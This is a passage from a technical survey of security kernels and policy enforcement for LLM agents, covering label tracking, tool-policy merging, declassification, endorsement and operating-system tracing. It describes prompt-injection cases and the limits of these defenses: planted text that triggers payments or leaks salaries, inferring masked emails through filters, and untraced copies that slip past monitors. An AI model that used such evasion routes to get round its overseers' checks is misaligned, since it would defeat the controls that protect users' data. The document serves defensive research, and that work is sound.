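The first four results are meets, so the order of the policies doesn't matter, but the conditions must still be grouped correctly. If the agent asks for issues that are "urgent or assigned to Ana" and the policy adds "in project X", the combined query must be "(urgent or assigned to Ana) and in project X". Without the brackets, it could return urgent issues from every project. In Millstone and colleagues' experiments, the simulated backend mishandled combined queries in 116 trials of the main comparison, broadening a filter in 65 of them. A kernel has to deny the call if it can't verify that the backend will combine the conditions correctly.

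A query under a narrower policy can also return a row that the query under the broader policy didn't. If the broad query returns the first 100 issues in the company, and the narrow one returns the first 100 from Ana's team, the second list may include an issue that was too far down to appear in the first. The broader policy also permits that row, so the narrower one grants nothing new. The proofs therefore compare what policies permit, not what particular queries return.

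Masks are harder because the result can depend on the order in which they run. Suppose one policy replaces email addresses with `[address]` and another replaces Carla's name with `[name]`. Applied to `carla@example.com`, they give:

- address mask first: `[address]`
- name mask first: `[name]@example.com`

In the second case, the text no longer looks like an email address, so the address mask does not match it, and the domain, which the address mask alone would have hidden, stays visible. Taking the meet of the two policies does not determine which mask should run first.

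OBPE deals with this by running masks in a fixed order, letting full redaction replace any partial mask, and using replacement text that no later mask can match. This makes the result repeatable, but not necessarily the most restrictive. Millstone and colleagues therefore leave partial masks out of their proof that added restrictions only narrow a policy. The proof covers removing a field or redacting it completely.

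Filters and masks also make a bundle harder to review. OBPE writes its allow and deny rules in Cedar, a policy language with its own analysis tools. Those tools can show that two policies allow the same calls, but they don't check filters or masks, so the policies may still reveal different fields.

The extra complexity improves protection. With Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the agent, checks on calls and rows alone kept 46.7% of trials free of exposed data and forbidden changes. Removing fields as well raised this to 69.4%, and adding masks and limits on writing raised it to 100%. That last result comes from a fixed set of tasks and may not hold on others, because a mask that searches free text can always miss a secret written in an unexpected form.

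An agent can also learn about a hidden value from results that depend on it. In one trial, the kernel masked an email field but still let the agent filter on it. The agent searched for parts of addresses and reported two matching rows for `@partner` and one each for `yara` and `singh`. Banning filters on hidden fields would stop this, but it would also disable legitimate policies that select rows by those fields. To avoid that, the kernel would have to distinguish filters that the policy imposes from filters that the agent chooses.

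### Merging the policies of several tools

Bundles can also be divided by tool. Schneider, Faujdar and colleagues (2026), in *Securing Multi-Tool AI Agent Chains With Dynamic, Real-Time Compositional Policies*, describe a system from Microsoft called the Dynamic Security Control Compositor, or DSCC. Before a session starts, it takes the policies of all the tools that the agent requests and merges them into one. Each policy has six parts:

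| Part of a tool's policy | How DSCC merges it |
|---|---|
| A level for each security control: allow, restrict or deny | the strictest level |
| The highest sensitivity of data the tool handles | the highest |
| A ban on sending data outside the organization | one ban binds every tool |
| The direction in which data flows | one outbound tool makes the whole set outbound |
| The network zones where the tool may run | the zones that all tools share |
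| The longest permitted session | the shortest |

The controls come from NIST SP 800-53, a US government catalog of security measures. The merge has four steps:

1. DSCC rejects sets that contradict themselves, such as a tool whose data must stay inside the organization together with one that permits work on the public internet.
2. It selects the strictest level for each control.
3. It merges the parts that concern data. It rejects the set if a ban on sending, or data classified as Confidential or higher, meets an outbound tool, or if no common network zone remains.
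4. It checks whether the merged data flow would violate any boundary or flow control set to "deny".

DSCC either merges the set of policies into a single policy for the session or rejects the set and identifies the conflict. It has to merge the whole set at once, because checking pairs can miss a conflict. For example, if three tools may run in zones {A, B}, {B, C} and {A, C} respectively, every pair shares a zone but no zone is common to all three.

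Every merge takes a maximum, a minimum or an intersection, so adding a tool to a chain can tighten the policy but never loosen it. When someone proposes another tool for an approved chain, a reviewer can concentrate on what that tool adds. However, each tool an agent requests can tighten its policy, even if the agent never uses that tool.

DSCC has two modes. In clearance mode, the default, every tool must be cleared for the most sensitive data in the chain. In taint mode, a tool with a lower clearance may process that data, but the output keeps the higher classification. Both modes stop data classified above Public from reaching an outbound tool.

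Schneider and colleagues tried every combination of the 16 policies in a sample catalog. Clearance mode blocked 79.2% of pairs and 95.5% of triples, and taint mode blocked 42.5% and 60.5%. These rates depend on the catalog. Clearance mode never combines policies from different levels, so it blocks more combinations when a catalog's policies are spread more evenly across the levels.

The catalog's email policy shows the drawback of this. It covers Internal data, records that the tool sends data out, and sets the control on crossing the organization's boundary to "deny", so neither mode lets it combine with any other policy in the catalog. Ana's request would fail before the assistant had read anything. Schneider and colleagues argue that such mistakes are acceptable because people can notice and correct an unnecessary block but cannot recall leaked data. But a tool policy that records only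 whether data leaves the organization cannot distinguish Carla from a stranger, so correcting this mistake would require labels that name recipients.

During the session, DSCC also raises the classification to match the data the agent actually reads, and it ends the session if a forbidden transmission is about to happen. All three run-time checks in the paper depend on an explicit ban on sending. If a tool meant for public documents opened a Confidential file whose label lacked the ban, the session's classification would rise, but none of those checks would stop a later upload.

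### Rules over a graph of causes

Some rules depend on what caused a call, and a chronological log does not reliably show causes. Suppose Ana has one agent checking the budget while another summarizes Ben's notes and emails Carla. The log may show the budget read just before the email, although the agent that sent the email never received any budget data.

Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, built a monitor called FORGE that records events as a graph. The events are messages, tool calls and tool results, and an edge runs from one event to another if the second may depend on the first. Before a call runs, FORGE follows the edges backward from it and applies rules written in Datalog, a language for deriving new facts from known ones. In plain notation, a rule for Ana's budget might be:

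```
from_budget(e)  if  e is a result of reading the budget
from_budget(e)  if  e depends on f, and from_budget(f)
deny(a)         if  a is an email, from_budget(a),
                    and some recipient may not read the budget
```

The second line refers to itself, so it follows the budget through any number of messages and tools. In the example, the rule denies an email that depends on the read of the budget but not the email from the other agent.

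Sistla and colleagues show that without this kind of recursion, rules need a separate pattern for each sequence of copying actions. Dogwood, a rule language from Amazon Web Services, matches patterns in a log of past events. A rule can deny the upload of a file that the agent copied directly from a secret one, but a copy of that copy needs another pattern. With m kinds of copying action, covering chains of up to k copies takes m + m² + … + mᵏ patterns. For three kinds of action and four copies that is 120, and a fifth copy evades them all. Tether avoids this by passing a label along with each copy. FORGE's graph also keeps the individual events, so its rules can check facts that no label records, such as whether a particular approval came before the call.

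When a single agent has a single conversation, the graph is as coarse as a context label, because FORGE treats a model's reply as dependent on every message the model received. The graph helps when several agents divide the work.

Datalog treats any fact it can't derive as false, so a missing record can make FORGE wrongly deny or wrongly allow a call. If a rule requires an approval and its record is missing, FORGE denies the call. If an edge from the budget is missing, FORGE may allow an email that it should have stopped. Extra edges are safer, since for a rule like Ana's they can only cause unnecessary denials.

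### Who writes the rules

Writing rules by hand is slow. Sistla and colleagues note that practical policies for SELinux, a Linux security system, took about five years of work. For Tether's experiments, they had a language model propose a policy, then tested it on benchmark runs and checked it against a list of safety requirements. They repeated this until the policy met the requirements without blocking too much ordinary work. Because they refined the policy on benchmark runs, it may cause more false alarms on unfamiliar work than their results suggest.

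Organizations have many rules written in ordinary language, and a language model can translate them into formal rules. Palumbo and colleagues did this for a benchmark of airline and retail customer service, whose written policies run to hundreds of lines. They say the translation has no formal guarantee, because the model may omit a condition or invent one. They recommend checking that each requirement has at least one formal rule and that the original text justifies each rule.

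Even a faithfully translated rule can depend on an informal judgment. One of their airline rules denies a booking with checked bags unless the customer asked for bags. The rule is exact, but the system has to interpret the conversation to determine whether the customer asked.

Many rules can't be written in full ahead of time. *ActPlane* (Zheng, Wu et al., 2026) examined coding-agent instruction files from 64 popular software projects and found 1,127 rules that software could in principle check by observing files and actions. Only 26.4% of these rules specified every command and path they referred to. Another 64.2% depended on knowledge of the project, such as which command runs "the full test suite", and 9.4% depended on the current task, such as a ban on updating dependencies without approval.

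ActPlane lets the agent write rules for itself and enforces them through the operating system. An agent that reads "run tests before committing" can look up the test command and declare a rule that blocks any commit until that command has succeeded. This helps an honest agent that might forget the instruction, but it gives no protection against a compromised agent, which could declare a useless rule or none at all.

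Protection has to come from rules that a privileged process loads before the agent starts. The agent can add to these rules but can't weaken them, much as an OBPE agent policy can't exceed the owner's ceiling. ActPlane gives rules this higher authority based on when they were loaded, regardless of who wrote them. Another language model may write them, so someone still has to check them before the agent starts.

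### Checking a bundle against every possible run

Testing a bundle on sample runs can reveal mistakes but can't rule them out. Tether lets an author state a condition that must never occur and then prove that no run can reach it. A verification query has three parts: a policy, a starting state (or an assumption about it), and a description of a bad state. The policy is safe for that query if

for every sequence of actions a₁, …, aₘ, the state reached under the policy is not bad.

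One query for the experimental policy asks whether secret data can ever enter the agent's context. Its confidentiality levels are Public, Internal, Sensitive and Secret, in rising order. The query assumes that the context starts at Sensitive or below, and the bad state is a context above Sensitive. The proof works by induction, and in outline it runs like this:

1. At the start, the context is at or below Sensitive by assumption.
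2. Only two kinds of action can raise the context label: reading stored data and receiving data from the network. The policy allows either one only if the data is at or below Sensitive.
3. The new context label is the join of the old label and the data's label. Both are at or below Sensitive, so their join is too.
4. Every other action leaves the context label unchanged, and so does every denied action.

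The condition therefore holds after every step of a run of any length. If the author had forgotten the rule about receiving data, the proof would fail at step 2, and receiving data from a host labelled Secret would by itself be a counterexample.

Sistla and colleagues use a language model to look for a proof that a policy meets a given condition, or for a counterexample. Lean checks whatever the model produces, so nobody has to trust the model. If the model finds neither, the query remains open. They proved seven such conditions for the experimental policy. One is that an agent that has read sensitive or untrusted data can never gain administrator privileges.

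These proofs hold for any initial labels, including wrong ones. If a salary file gets the default label of public and trusted, the agent may upload it without violating the proved condition against leaking secret data, because the file was never labelled secret.

A label can also be too low for a file that the author did consider. The printed defaults classify `/etc/shadow`, where Linux stores password hashes, as Internal. The policy lets Internal data go to any host that is on the task's list of declared hosts and isn't blocked, and by default that list accepts every host. Unless someone sets a stricter label or a narrower list, the policy would allow that file to be uploaded to any host that isn't blocked, and all seven proved conditions would still hold.

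A proof also can't show that a policy matches what its author intended. A query rules out only the bad state that someone thought to describe. Sistla and colleagues acknowledge that an agent can put malicious code into a file it may edit without breaking any data-flow rule. For Ana's bundle, an author could prove that no email ever carries budget data to Carla. The same proof would hold if Ana had meant to let Carla see the budget but had forgotten to add her to its readers.

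## How a denied call can become permitted

In one task that Kravchenko and colleagues wrote to test APPA, the user asks an agent to confirm that an employee's personnel file exists, log the check, and then email a routine update to the whole company. The update contains nothing confidential, but the agent has already read a confidential file, so its context label no longer permits the whole company as readers, and the kernel denies the email.

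Kravchenko and colleagues show that with u possible readers and t levels of trust, the context label can rise at most u + t − 1 times. With three possible readers (Ana, Ben and Carla) and two levels of trust, the limit is four. After four rises, the context has no permitted readers and no trust. Further reading can't restrict the agent any more, but the agent can't email anyone or take any action that requires a trusted context.

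Since a join never removes a restriction, normal operation can't reverse this. Hidden variables can keep the label from rising in the first place. Once it has risen, a person or a trusted program has to decide that the rule should not apply in this case. There are two kinds of exception:

- **Declassification** deliberately relaxes a confidentiality label. For example, Ana lets Carla read a summary whose label permits only Ana and Ben.
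- **Endorsement** deliberately raises the trust given to data. For example, Ana checks Ben's notes and tells the kernel to treat them as trusted.

Either one breaks noninterference, so researchers have looked for weaker guarantees that still limit what an attacker can do with an exception.

### Robust declassification

Zdancewic and Myers (2001), in *Robust Declassification*, introduced one such guarantee. Myers, Sabelfeld and Zdancewic, in *Enforcing Robust Declassification and Qualified Robustness*, restated it for a programming language. Attackers must not be able to affect what information a program releases, or whether it releases any. An attacker who interferes with the program then learns no more than one who only watches it. Take this program:

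```
if send_total:
    email(carla, declassify(total))
```

The declassification is robust if attackers can't control whether the program releases something or what it releases. An attacker could control the first by setting `send_total` and the second by copying another secret into `total`.

Testing this takes four runs, with two secrets and two attacks. Let view(s, a) be what the attacker sees when the secret is s and the attacker's input is a. Leaving aside runs that never finish, a program is robust if, for all secrets s₁ and s₂ and all inputs a₁ and a₂:

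if view(s₁, a₁) = view(s₂, a₁), then view(s₁, a₂) = view(s₂, a₂).

Suppose that Carla can add text to Ben's notes, and that the agent sends her the budget total whenever the notes ask for it. She then sees:

| Budget total | Notes don't ask | Notes ask |
|---|---|---|
| $90,000 | no total | $90,000 |
| $100,000 | no total | $100,000 |

The two budgets look the same to her in one column and different in the other, so the release is not robust. If the agent always sent her the total, the budgets would look different in both columns and the release would be robust. A robust release can therefore still be unwise, and Myers and colleagues do not present robustness as a complete test of security.

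Their type system enforces robustness by letting a program declassify data only if no untrusted source has influenced the data or the decision to declassify it. FIDES comes close to this when it allows an otherwise forbidden email because the decision to send it came from a trusted context. But if the policy accepts untrusted text in the email's body, an attacker may still affect what goes out. Suppose Ana asks for an email containing a summary of the notes and the budget's headline figure. A line planted in the notes could make the isolated model include every salary, even though she chose to send the email.

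A complete ban on outside influence would rule out some legitimate programs. In Battleship, for example, the opponent has to choose which square the player reveals. Myers and colleagues therefore let the program endorse the opponent's choice. The resulting property, qualified robustness, treats an endorsed value as if it could have been anything, so influence through that value doesn't count as a violation. The program must decide to endorse at a trusted point, or an attacker could trigger the endorsement too.

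### Nonmalleable information flow

Endorsement creates dangers of its own. Cecchetti, Myers and Arden (2017), in *Nonmalleable Information Flow Control*, illustrate them with a sealed-bid auction:

1. Alice submits a bid that Bob can't read. The auctioneer endorses it and broadcasts it, still sealed.
2. Bob constructs his own bid by adding 1 to Alice's, without ever seeing the number.
3. The auctioneer endorses Bob's bid and opens both.

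Bob always wins and pays the lowest winning price. Earlier rules for robust declassification accept the program because the auctioneer endorsed both bids before opening them. The auctioneer's mistake was endorsing a value that Bob could write but not read.

An agent could make the same mistake. Suppose a supplier emails Ana, "Our price is one dollar below the lowest quote you have." Her agent looks up the competing quotes and calculates the price. If Ana endorses that price as the supplier's quote, the supplier wins without having seen the others.

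Cecchetti and colleagues prevent this with transparent endorsement, which allows a program to endorse only information that its authors could have read. The formal condition mirrors the one for declassification. Let trusted(s, a) be the trusted data in a run with secret s and attacker's input a. Then:

if trusted(s₁, a₁) = trusted(s₁, a₂), then trusted(s₂, a₁) = trusted(s₂, a₂).

A secret must not determine how much an attacker can influence trusted data. Nonmalleable information flow combines this condition with robust declassification and applies both throughout a run. Robust declassification applies as long as the attacks being compared have produced the same trusted data, and the condition on endorsement applies as long as the secrets being compared have produced the same public data. Information that a program has already released or endorsed can therefore influence later declassifications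 and endorsements. The definition also excludes attacks that reveal less only because the attacker chose them badly.

The term "nonmalleable information flow" comes from cryptography, where an encryption scheme is malleable if someone can turn one encrypted message into a related one. Cecchetti and colleagues prove that every program that type-checks in their small language has nonmalleable information flow. The language also never lets a program release or endorse data that an attacker can influence but not read.

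Ben's notes may well be such data. If he pasted in a passage from an outsider who can't read the notes, endorsing the notes would break the rule. Ana would have to endorse the passage while the outsider could still read it, before Ben combined it with private text.

### One bit from untrusted text

FIDES can base an exception on the size of an answer. Costa and colleagues order types of output by how much information they can carry:

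yes or no ≤ a choice from a fixed list ≤ free text

A value's label then combines its usual security label with its type. A policy can therefore accept an untrusted yes-or-no value from an email, since it carries at most one bit, but refuse free text from the same email.

In their example, a user asks the agent to read three emails and create a calendar event if one of them requests a meeting:

1. The agent fetches the emails into a hidden variable.
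2. An isolated model answers whether there is a meeting request.
3. The main model reads only that yes or no.
4. If the answer is yes, the isolated model extracts the date, time and participants into another variable.
5. The main model passes that variable to the calendar tool without reading it.

A yes or no can't carry a new instruction, so it is very unlikely to hijack the main model. If the answer is wrong, the user gets an unwanted event and can delete it. But the details in step 4 are still untrusted, so the calendar tool's policy has to allow untrusted arguments.

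Restricting the isolated model to a yes-or-no answer does not always prevent an improper payment. Suppose Ana says, "Pay the contractor $4,000 if Ben's notes say the work is finished." The kernel sets the amount and the account from her request and trusted records, and the isolated model answers only whether the work is finished. If the contractor has managed to insert the sentence "All work is complete" into the notes, the model answers yes and the payment goes out. The restriction works as designed, since the contractor cannot change the amount or the account, but he can still trigger the payment by controlling the answer.

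The number of bits therefore limits how many outcomes an attacker can choose between, but not how much harm each one does. A one-bit exception is reasonable when the user would accept either outcome even if an attacker chose it. For Ana's payment, the answer should come from a source she trusts for that fact, or she should confirm it herself.

The limit also applies to each answer separately. Joining two yes-or-no labels gives another yes-or-no label, so the label doesn't show how many questions the agent has asked. Twenty yes-or-no answers can distinguish more than a million possibilities, enough to identify a budget total to the dollar if an attacker chooses the questions. A kernel that releases single bits from secret data also has to control who chooses the questions and how many it answers. Costa and colleagues left constrained outputs out of their AgentDojo experiments because most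 of the tasks didn't need them, so those results provide no evidence about this kind of exception.

### Endorsing data or approving calls

Kolluri and colleagues built an agent called PRUDENTIA on top of FIDES to involve a person less often. PRUDENTIA gives its model the label of its context and the policy on each tool, which FIDES does not, so the model can plan to avoid denials. Before opening a hidden variable, the model is supposed to call a planning tool, which requires a reason for reading the contents and a list of the calls planned afterwards.

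If the agent does need the contents, it can ask the user to endorse them. The kernel then relabels the data as trusted, and the context stays trusted. The agent can also open the variable without endorsement. This makes the context untrusted, but the agent can ask the user to approve each later call that fails a check. The second option is better when the agent only has to read something and answer, because it then needs no help from the user.

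In the paper's example, a harmless but untrusted email contains a to-do list of ten items, and each item requires a call that only a trusted context may make. The user can endorse the email once or approve ten calls. These are different decisions:

| | Endorsing the email | Approving the ten calls |
|---|---|---|
| What the user sees | the text, before the agent acts on it | each call, with its arguments |
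| What she has to verify | that the whole text is safe for the agent to follow | that each call is one she wants |
| What she can't yet see | the calls the model will make | the calls still to come |
| Result of one mistake | planted text can prompt any number of later calls | one wrong call |

Endorsement suits a short list that Ana can read in full and that comes from a sender she can identify. It is riskier for a long document, where she could miss an extra instruction on the last page. Even if every item is genuine, the model may misread one, and Ana won't see the resulting call before it runs.

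A mistaken endorsement can also expose secrets, because PRUDENTIA lets data out if the call passes the trusted-action policy alone. If Ana endorses an email with a hidden instruction to send the budget to a stranger, the context remains trusted and the call passes that policy, even though the stranger is not allowed to read the budget. Endorsing untrusted data can therefore let an attacker control what is declassified, so a guarantee that covers only declassification is not enough.

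Kolluri and colleagues decided against letting users declassify data in advance. They argue that whether releasing private data is appropriate depends heavily on the situation, which the user can judge better from an actual call. If Ana marked the budget as readable by Carla, the change would apply to every later email, whereas if she approves a single email, she can see exactly what Carla will get.

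### Rulings, sanitizers, casts and branches

When APPA denies a call, it gives the agent a list of the exceptions that the policy provides for. They fall into four types:

| Exception | Effect | What the system has to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Ruling | permits one exact call | the authority that gives it |
| Sanitizer | replaces data with a cleaned version under a less restrictive label | the cleaning code |
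| Cast | finds a label for data that had none | the procedure that finds it |
| Child branch | keeps a restriction out of the main context | the limits on what the branch returns |

A ruling comes from an authority, which may be a person, a fixed set of rules or another language model. Each authority has a mandate that limits what it can approve. Ana's mandate might let her release text based on the budget to colleagues but not to outside addresses. The ruling covers only the exact call the kernel will run, so it no longer applies if the recipient or the text changes. It doesn't change the context label, so a second email to Carla would need a second ruling.

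Sanitizers suit cases where only part of the data is sensitive. In one test task, the agent has to email the name of a new employee's onboarding buddy, which it finds in a confidential personnel file. A redaction program removes the other personal details and returns a version that the agent may send. The policy states in advance which labels the program may accept and which it may assign to its output. But if the program misses a detail, the kernel will treat that detail as safe to send.

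A child branch lets the agent read something without restricting its main context. Suppose a support agent has to read a public web page about a fault and then update an internal database:

1. Before the branch reads the page, the main agent fixes the form of the answer, such as a ticket number, a severity level and a component from a list. The form can't include free text.
2. The branch starts with a copy of the conversation so far and the same context label. With a fresh label, it could send out secrets that the main agent had already read.
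3. The branch reads the page, which raises only its own label.
4. The kernel checks that the answer has the right form and discards the branch's conversation.

A malicious page can still make the branch report the wrong severity, just as the contractor's sentence could trigger the payment. Kravchenko and colleagues therefore keep the answer untrusted unless the policy explicitly promotes it. The answer also stays secret unless the policy explicitly allows its release, because even a choice from a short list can leak a little information. Discarding a branch doesn't undo the actions it has taken.

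### The recovery theorem

Kravchenko and colleagues use these exceptions to work out whether a denied call can ever go ahead. Their theorem starts from a context label L, a set E of completed effects, and one fixed call that has failed at least one check.

**Reading more cannot repair a failed release check.** Suppose Carla is not among the permitted readers of L. If the agent reads data with label d, the new context label is L ⊔ d, and

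readers(L ⊔ d) = readers(L) ∩ readers(d) ⊆ readers(L).

Carla was not in readers(L), so she can't be in a subset of it. The same argument applies to trust, which a join can lower but never raise. Repeating the step covers any number of reads. The argument assumes the list of recipients stays fixed.

**Only registered transitions can help.** Apart from reads, the state in APPA's model changes only when a tool completes an effect or the system uses one of the exceptions above. What can help depends on which check failed:

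| Reason for the denial | Possible remedy |
|---|---|
| A recipient may not read the data, or the data is not trusted enough | a ruling, a sanitizer or a cast |
| A required earlier action has not happened | performing it, or a ruling that waives it |
| A forbidden earlier action has already happened | only a ruling that waives the ban |
| The call would restrict the context, and the agent has not accepted this | accepting the restriction, or using a branch |

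The remedies in the first row don't always work. In the proof, using a sanitizer or cast joins another label to L, and a join cannot make Carla a permitted reader again. Sanitizers and casts help if the problem is in data that the call itself would fetch, or in a label that the kernel hasn't yet found. If the agent has already read the budget, a sanitizer can't change the context label, and a branch wouldn't help because it would inherit that label. To send this email to Carla in the same run, the agent needs a ruling.

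If some sequence of registered transitions would remove every obstacle to the call, a search will find one. Otherwise, it reports that none exists. The search can explore every reachable state because there are finitely many labels, effects and requirements, and it records the states it has visited to avoid loops.

The search is complete only with respect to that model. It may find that Ana can approve the email, but it can't determine whether she will. It also doesn't cover changes outside the system, such as the file server adding Carla to the budget's readers. Because the call is fixed, the search doesn't cover other plans either, such as starting again and summarizing the notes without opening the budget. An empty result means that no registered exception can make this call permitted, though there may be another way to do the task.

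The paper also proves that an attacker cannot use text they control to forge a ruling, widen a mandate or change a call after the authority has approved it. The attacker can still cause the agent to propose a harmful call and request a ruling on it. If the mandate covers the call, whether it is permitted depends on the authority's judgment.

### When approval becomes a habit

People who have to approve many calls may stop reading them. Kolluri and colleagues call this confirmation fatigue and cite earlier research on users becoming desensitized to security prompts. Costa and colleagues add that an attacker may persuade the user to approve something harmful. If Ana approves most exceptions, the guarantee may depend on her review, the least reliable part of the system.

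The main remedy is to ask for approval less often. A kernel that tracks labels can allow calls that comply with the policy and ask Ana only when a check fails, and PRUDENTIA also plans its work to avoid such failures. This should help, but nearly all the remaining requests will be legitimate, so approving them without reading will still usually be harmless. Planted text could also make more checks fail, which would increase the number of requests again.

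Kolluri and colleagues also point out that an attacker can't make the system skip a required prompt, because the kernel controls when prompts appear, but may be able to influence the prompt's text. They suggest showing the data's labels and origin, which the attacker can't alter, and leave the prompt design to future work. For an email to Carla, Ana might see a notice along with the "Allow" button that the text may contain budget figures and that Carla isn't allowed to read the budget.

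APPA's mandates limit the damage from a careless approval. If Ana may approve emails only to colleagues, she can't release the budget to a stranger, even if she clicks without looking. Each ruling also applies to only one call. These limits are the most dependable response to careless approvals because they work even when she isn't paying attention, but they can't stop a harmful call that falls within her mandate. Another model could replace her and wouldn't get tired, but it can also make mistakes, and an attacker may have shaped the request it reads.

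Neither group measured how well people judge these requests. PRUDENTIA's evaluation counts the interventions needed in tasks the agent completed, and assumes that users would approve those calls and reject any that came from an injection. Kravchenko and colleagues list approval fatigue as future work.

Asking for human approval less often also gives people fewer chances to catch mistakes that no attacker caused, such as deleting the calendar events that Ana wanted archived. Kolluri and colleagues acknowledge that label checks can replace human approval only as a defense against attacks.

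## Where the kernel stands and what it can observe

Suppose Ana's company gives her assistant another tool, `run_command`, which runs any command on her computer. The agent proposes `python make_report.py`. The command names only a script, but the script may open the budget, write several files and send data to a server. A kernel that checks only the arguments can't detect whether the script will open the budget. A tool description doesn't help either, because `run_command` could read or write almost anything.

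The kernel could try to predict a command's effects from its text, but Sistla and colleagues point out that scripts, pipelines and variables make this hard. Running the command to observe its effects is no better if it changes files or sends data before the kernel decides. How well a kernel can handle this depends on where it runs.

### Three positions

A kernel can run inside the agent's process, as a gateway in front of the tools, or at the operating system level.

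| Position | What it observes | What it misses | What it must trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's process | the conversation, its labels and each proposed call | what a tool does once it starts, and any call that skips the check | all the code in that process |
| Gateway | every request and result that passes through it | effects inside the tool, and any other route to it | the gateway, the tool descriptions and the absence of other routes |
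| Operating system | files, processes and network connections, whichever program uses them | what the user asked for, and what a remote service does | the operating system and the code that interprets its events |

The policy engine in Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit is a library that runs in the same process as the agent's code. The toolkit's documentation describes it as governance at the application level. Zou and colleagues object that compromised code in that process could change the policy or call a tool directly. An attacker might achieve this with planted text if one of the tools runs code in the process.

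Mozilla considered building taint tracking into its browser. In *Security layer*, a ticket in Mozilla's public bug tracker, a contributor with the username freddy proposed that the browser keep a taint state for each context, tag incoming data and define how taint passes to a model's output. Later steps would identify sensitive actions, enforce a policy on them and try out responses such as asking the user for permission. Mozilla closed the ticket as "WONTFIX", but the record doesn't show a decision against taint tracking. According to the closing comment, the proposal was not in the project's security alignment document, and developers had already built parts of the proposal, including ways to track taint flags and enforce rules on them. Further work could go into new, better-defined tickets.

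A gateway in a separate process keeps the policy out of reach of the agent's code. But the gateway must be the only route to the tools, so the agent can't, for example, have its own password for the mail server.

Enforcement at the operating system covers scripts and the programs they start, because a program normally needs a system call, a request to the operating system, to open a file or connect to a server. However, system calls reveal little about what an action means. An email to Carla and an email to a stranger may both appear as an encrypted connection to the same mail server, so a check on the recipient should still run before `send_email`.

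### Running a command before accepting its effects

Tether works at the level of the operating system, and it delays a command's effects until it has checked them. A component called Isolate handles each command like this:

1. Isolate places a temporary layer over the computer's files. The command can read the real files, but any changes it makes go into the layer.
2. Isolate records the system calls of the command and the processes it starts, using a Linux tool called `strace`.
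3. If the command sends a network request, a local proxy holds it. Tether checks everything the command has done so far and then forwards or drops the request.
4. Isolate translates the system calls into abstract actions, such as copying or uploading a file, and Tether's policy accepts or rejects each one.
5. If the policy accepts them all, Tether applies the changes to the real files. Otherwise, it discards the layer.

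If a script sends a permitted request and then does something forbidden, Tether can undo the file changes by discarding the layer, but it can't recall the request.

For step 4, Isolate keeps a list of the files that each process has read. If one process passes data to another, the second process takes on the first one's list. The same system call can then produce different abstract actions:

| What the process does | Files on its list | Abstract action |
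|---|---|---|
| Writes to a file | none | write from the agent's context |
| Writes to a file | one | copy that file |
| Writes to a file | several | combine those files |
| Sends data over the network | none | send from the agent's context |
| Sends data over the network | one or more | upload each of them |
| Prints to the terminal | one or more | the agent reads each of them |

For network traffic, system calls show only a numeric address, so Isolate gets the server's name from the proxy's records. It reports both the name and the address to the policy, which prevents a false name from hiding the real destination.

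A single command can make thousands of system calls, and Isolate leaves out some harmless ones. For example, it ignores the system files that every program reads at startup, unless something has modified them.

### The same upload, allowed and then denied

The earlier example of the sensitive inventory, `servers.csv`, shows how the translation and the labels work together. Here the agent also prepares a second file, a status page based on a public template:

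| Command | Abstract action | Label of the file sent or written | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Upload the report | upload the report to GitHub | public | allow |
| 2. Copy the inventory over the report | copy the inventory to the report | sensitive, after the copy | allow |
| 3. Upload the report | upload the report to GitHub | sensitive | deny |
| 4. Copy the template to the status page | copy the template to the status page | public, after the copy | allow |
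| 5. Upload the status page | upload the status page to GitHub | public | allow |

In the first upload, the `curl` program opens and reads the report, connects to GitHub's server and sends the data. The third command is identical to the first and leads to the same abstract action, so any check that evaluates each command on its own must return the same result for both.

Sistla and colleagues compare this with the policy language Cedar and NVIDIA's OpenShell. Cedar evaluates each request separately, so a rule that permits the first upload also permits the third. OpenShell restricts which files and servers an agent can use, but its rules can't connect the data in a request with the inventory it came from.

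Amazon's Strands Box comes closer because it combines the Dogwood rule language with its own shell, which records the files each command reads and writes, so a rule can catch the copy in step 2. But Box records these events only for the commands its shell implements, and Dogwood's problem with longer chains of copies remains. A rule against uploading any file written after the agent read the inventory would catch every chain, but it would also block the harmless status page.

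### False alarms and effects that remain untraced

Because Tether can't observe how a program uses the files it reads, it sometimes raises false alarms. The command `grep -r`, which searches every file in a folder, may open a secret file but print only a line from a public one. Tether then treats the agent as having read the secret file too, and blocks what the agent does next. Reads of sensitive or secret files, including searches like this, caused 17 of Tether's 74 false alarms on coding tasks. Avoiding them would require tracking data inside each program, which system calls don't show.

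The opposite mistake is more dangerous. If Isolate misses a copy, the new file's label may be too low, and Tether may allow an upload it should have denied. The Lean proofs start from the abstract actions, so they don't cover errors in the translation.

Sistla and colleagues therefore tested the translation on randomly generated sequences of file operations with known correct results. They carried out each operation by a randomly chosen method, such as a chain of programs or a direct transfer inside the operating system, and compared Tether's decision and final labels with the expected ones. These tests, together with trials against an adversarial agent, exposed gaps such as incorrect handling of hard links, which give one file several names. The researchers fixed these gaps, but such tests can't prove that no others remain.

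Some activity is outside what Tether can trace:

- **Background processes.** Tracing ends when the main command finishes. Tether pauses any process that is still running and can then resume it or stop it.
- **Databases.** Tether can detect a connection to a database but doesn't follow data through its queries.
- **Encrypted web traffic.** The prototype decrypts it only for the simulated services used in the tests.
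- **Other ways to move data.** Some operating system features bypass the ordinary calls for reading and writing, so Tether blocks access to them.

A stricter policy can also block background processes and databases altogether. This prevents untraced flows through them, but the agent can no longer do work that needs them.

Tether's guarantee depends on the operating system, the tracer, the file layer, the proxy, the translation and Lean, but not on a language model making the right decision, even though a model helped write the policy and its proofs.

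### ActPlane's checks inside the operating system

ActPlane checks each operation as it happens instead of holding back a command's effects. It uses eBPF, which runs small programs inside the Linux kernel, to monitor file access, network connections and new processes. Each process, file and network endpoint carries a set of labels, which spread when a process starts another, reads or writes a file, or makes a connection. For example, a process that reads `.env`, where developers often keep passwords, takes on that file's label, and a rule can then stop the process from connecting to an outside server.

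A rule can respond to a violation in three ways:

- `block` stops the operation before it happens.
- `kill` ends the process after the operation.
- `notify` sends the agent a message and lets it continue.

For secrets, `block` is safer than `kill`, which can't recall data that has already been sent. Rules can also depend on the order of events. For example, the earlier rule about testing before a commit can require that the tests passed after the last edit. A rule that names one program doesn't cover another that does the same job, but ActPlane can still apply its file and network rules to the second program.

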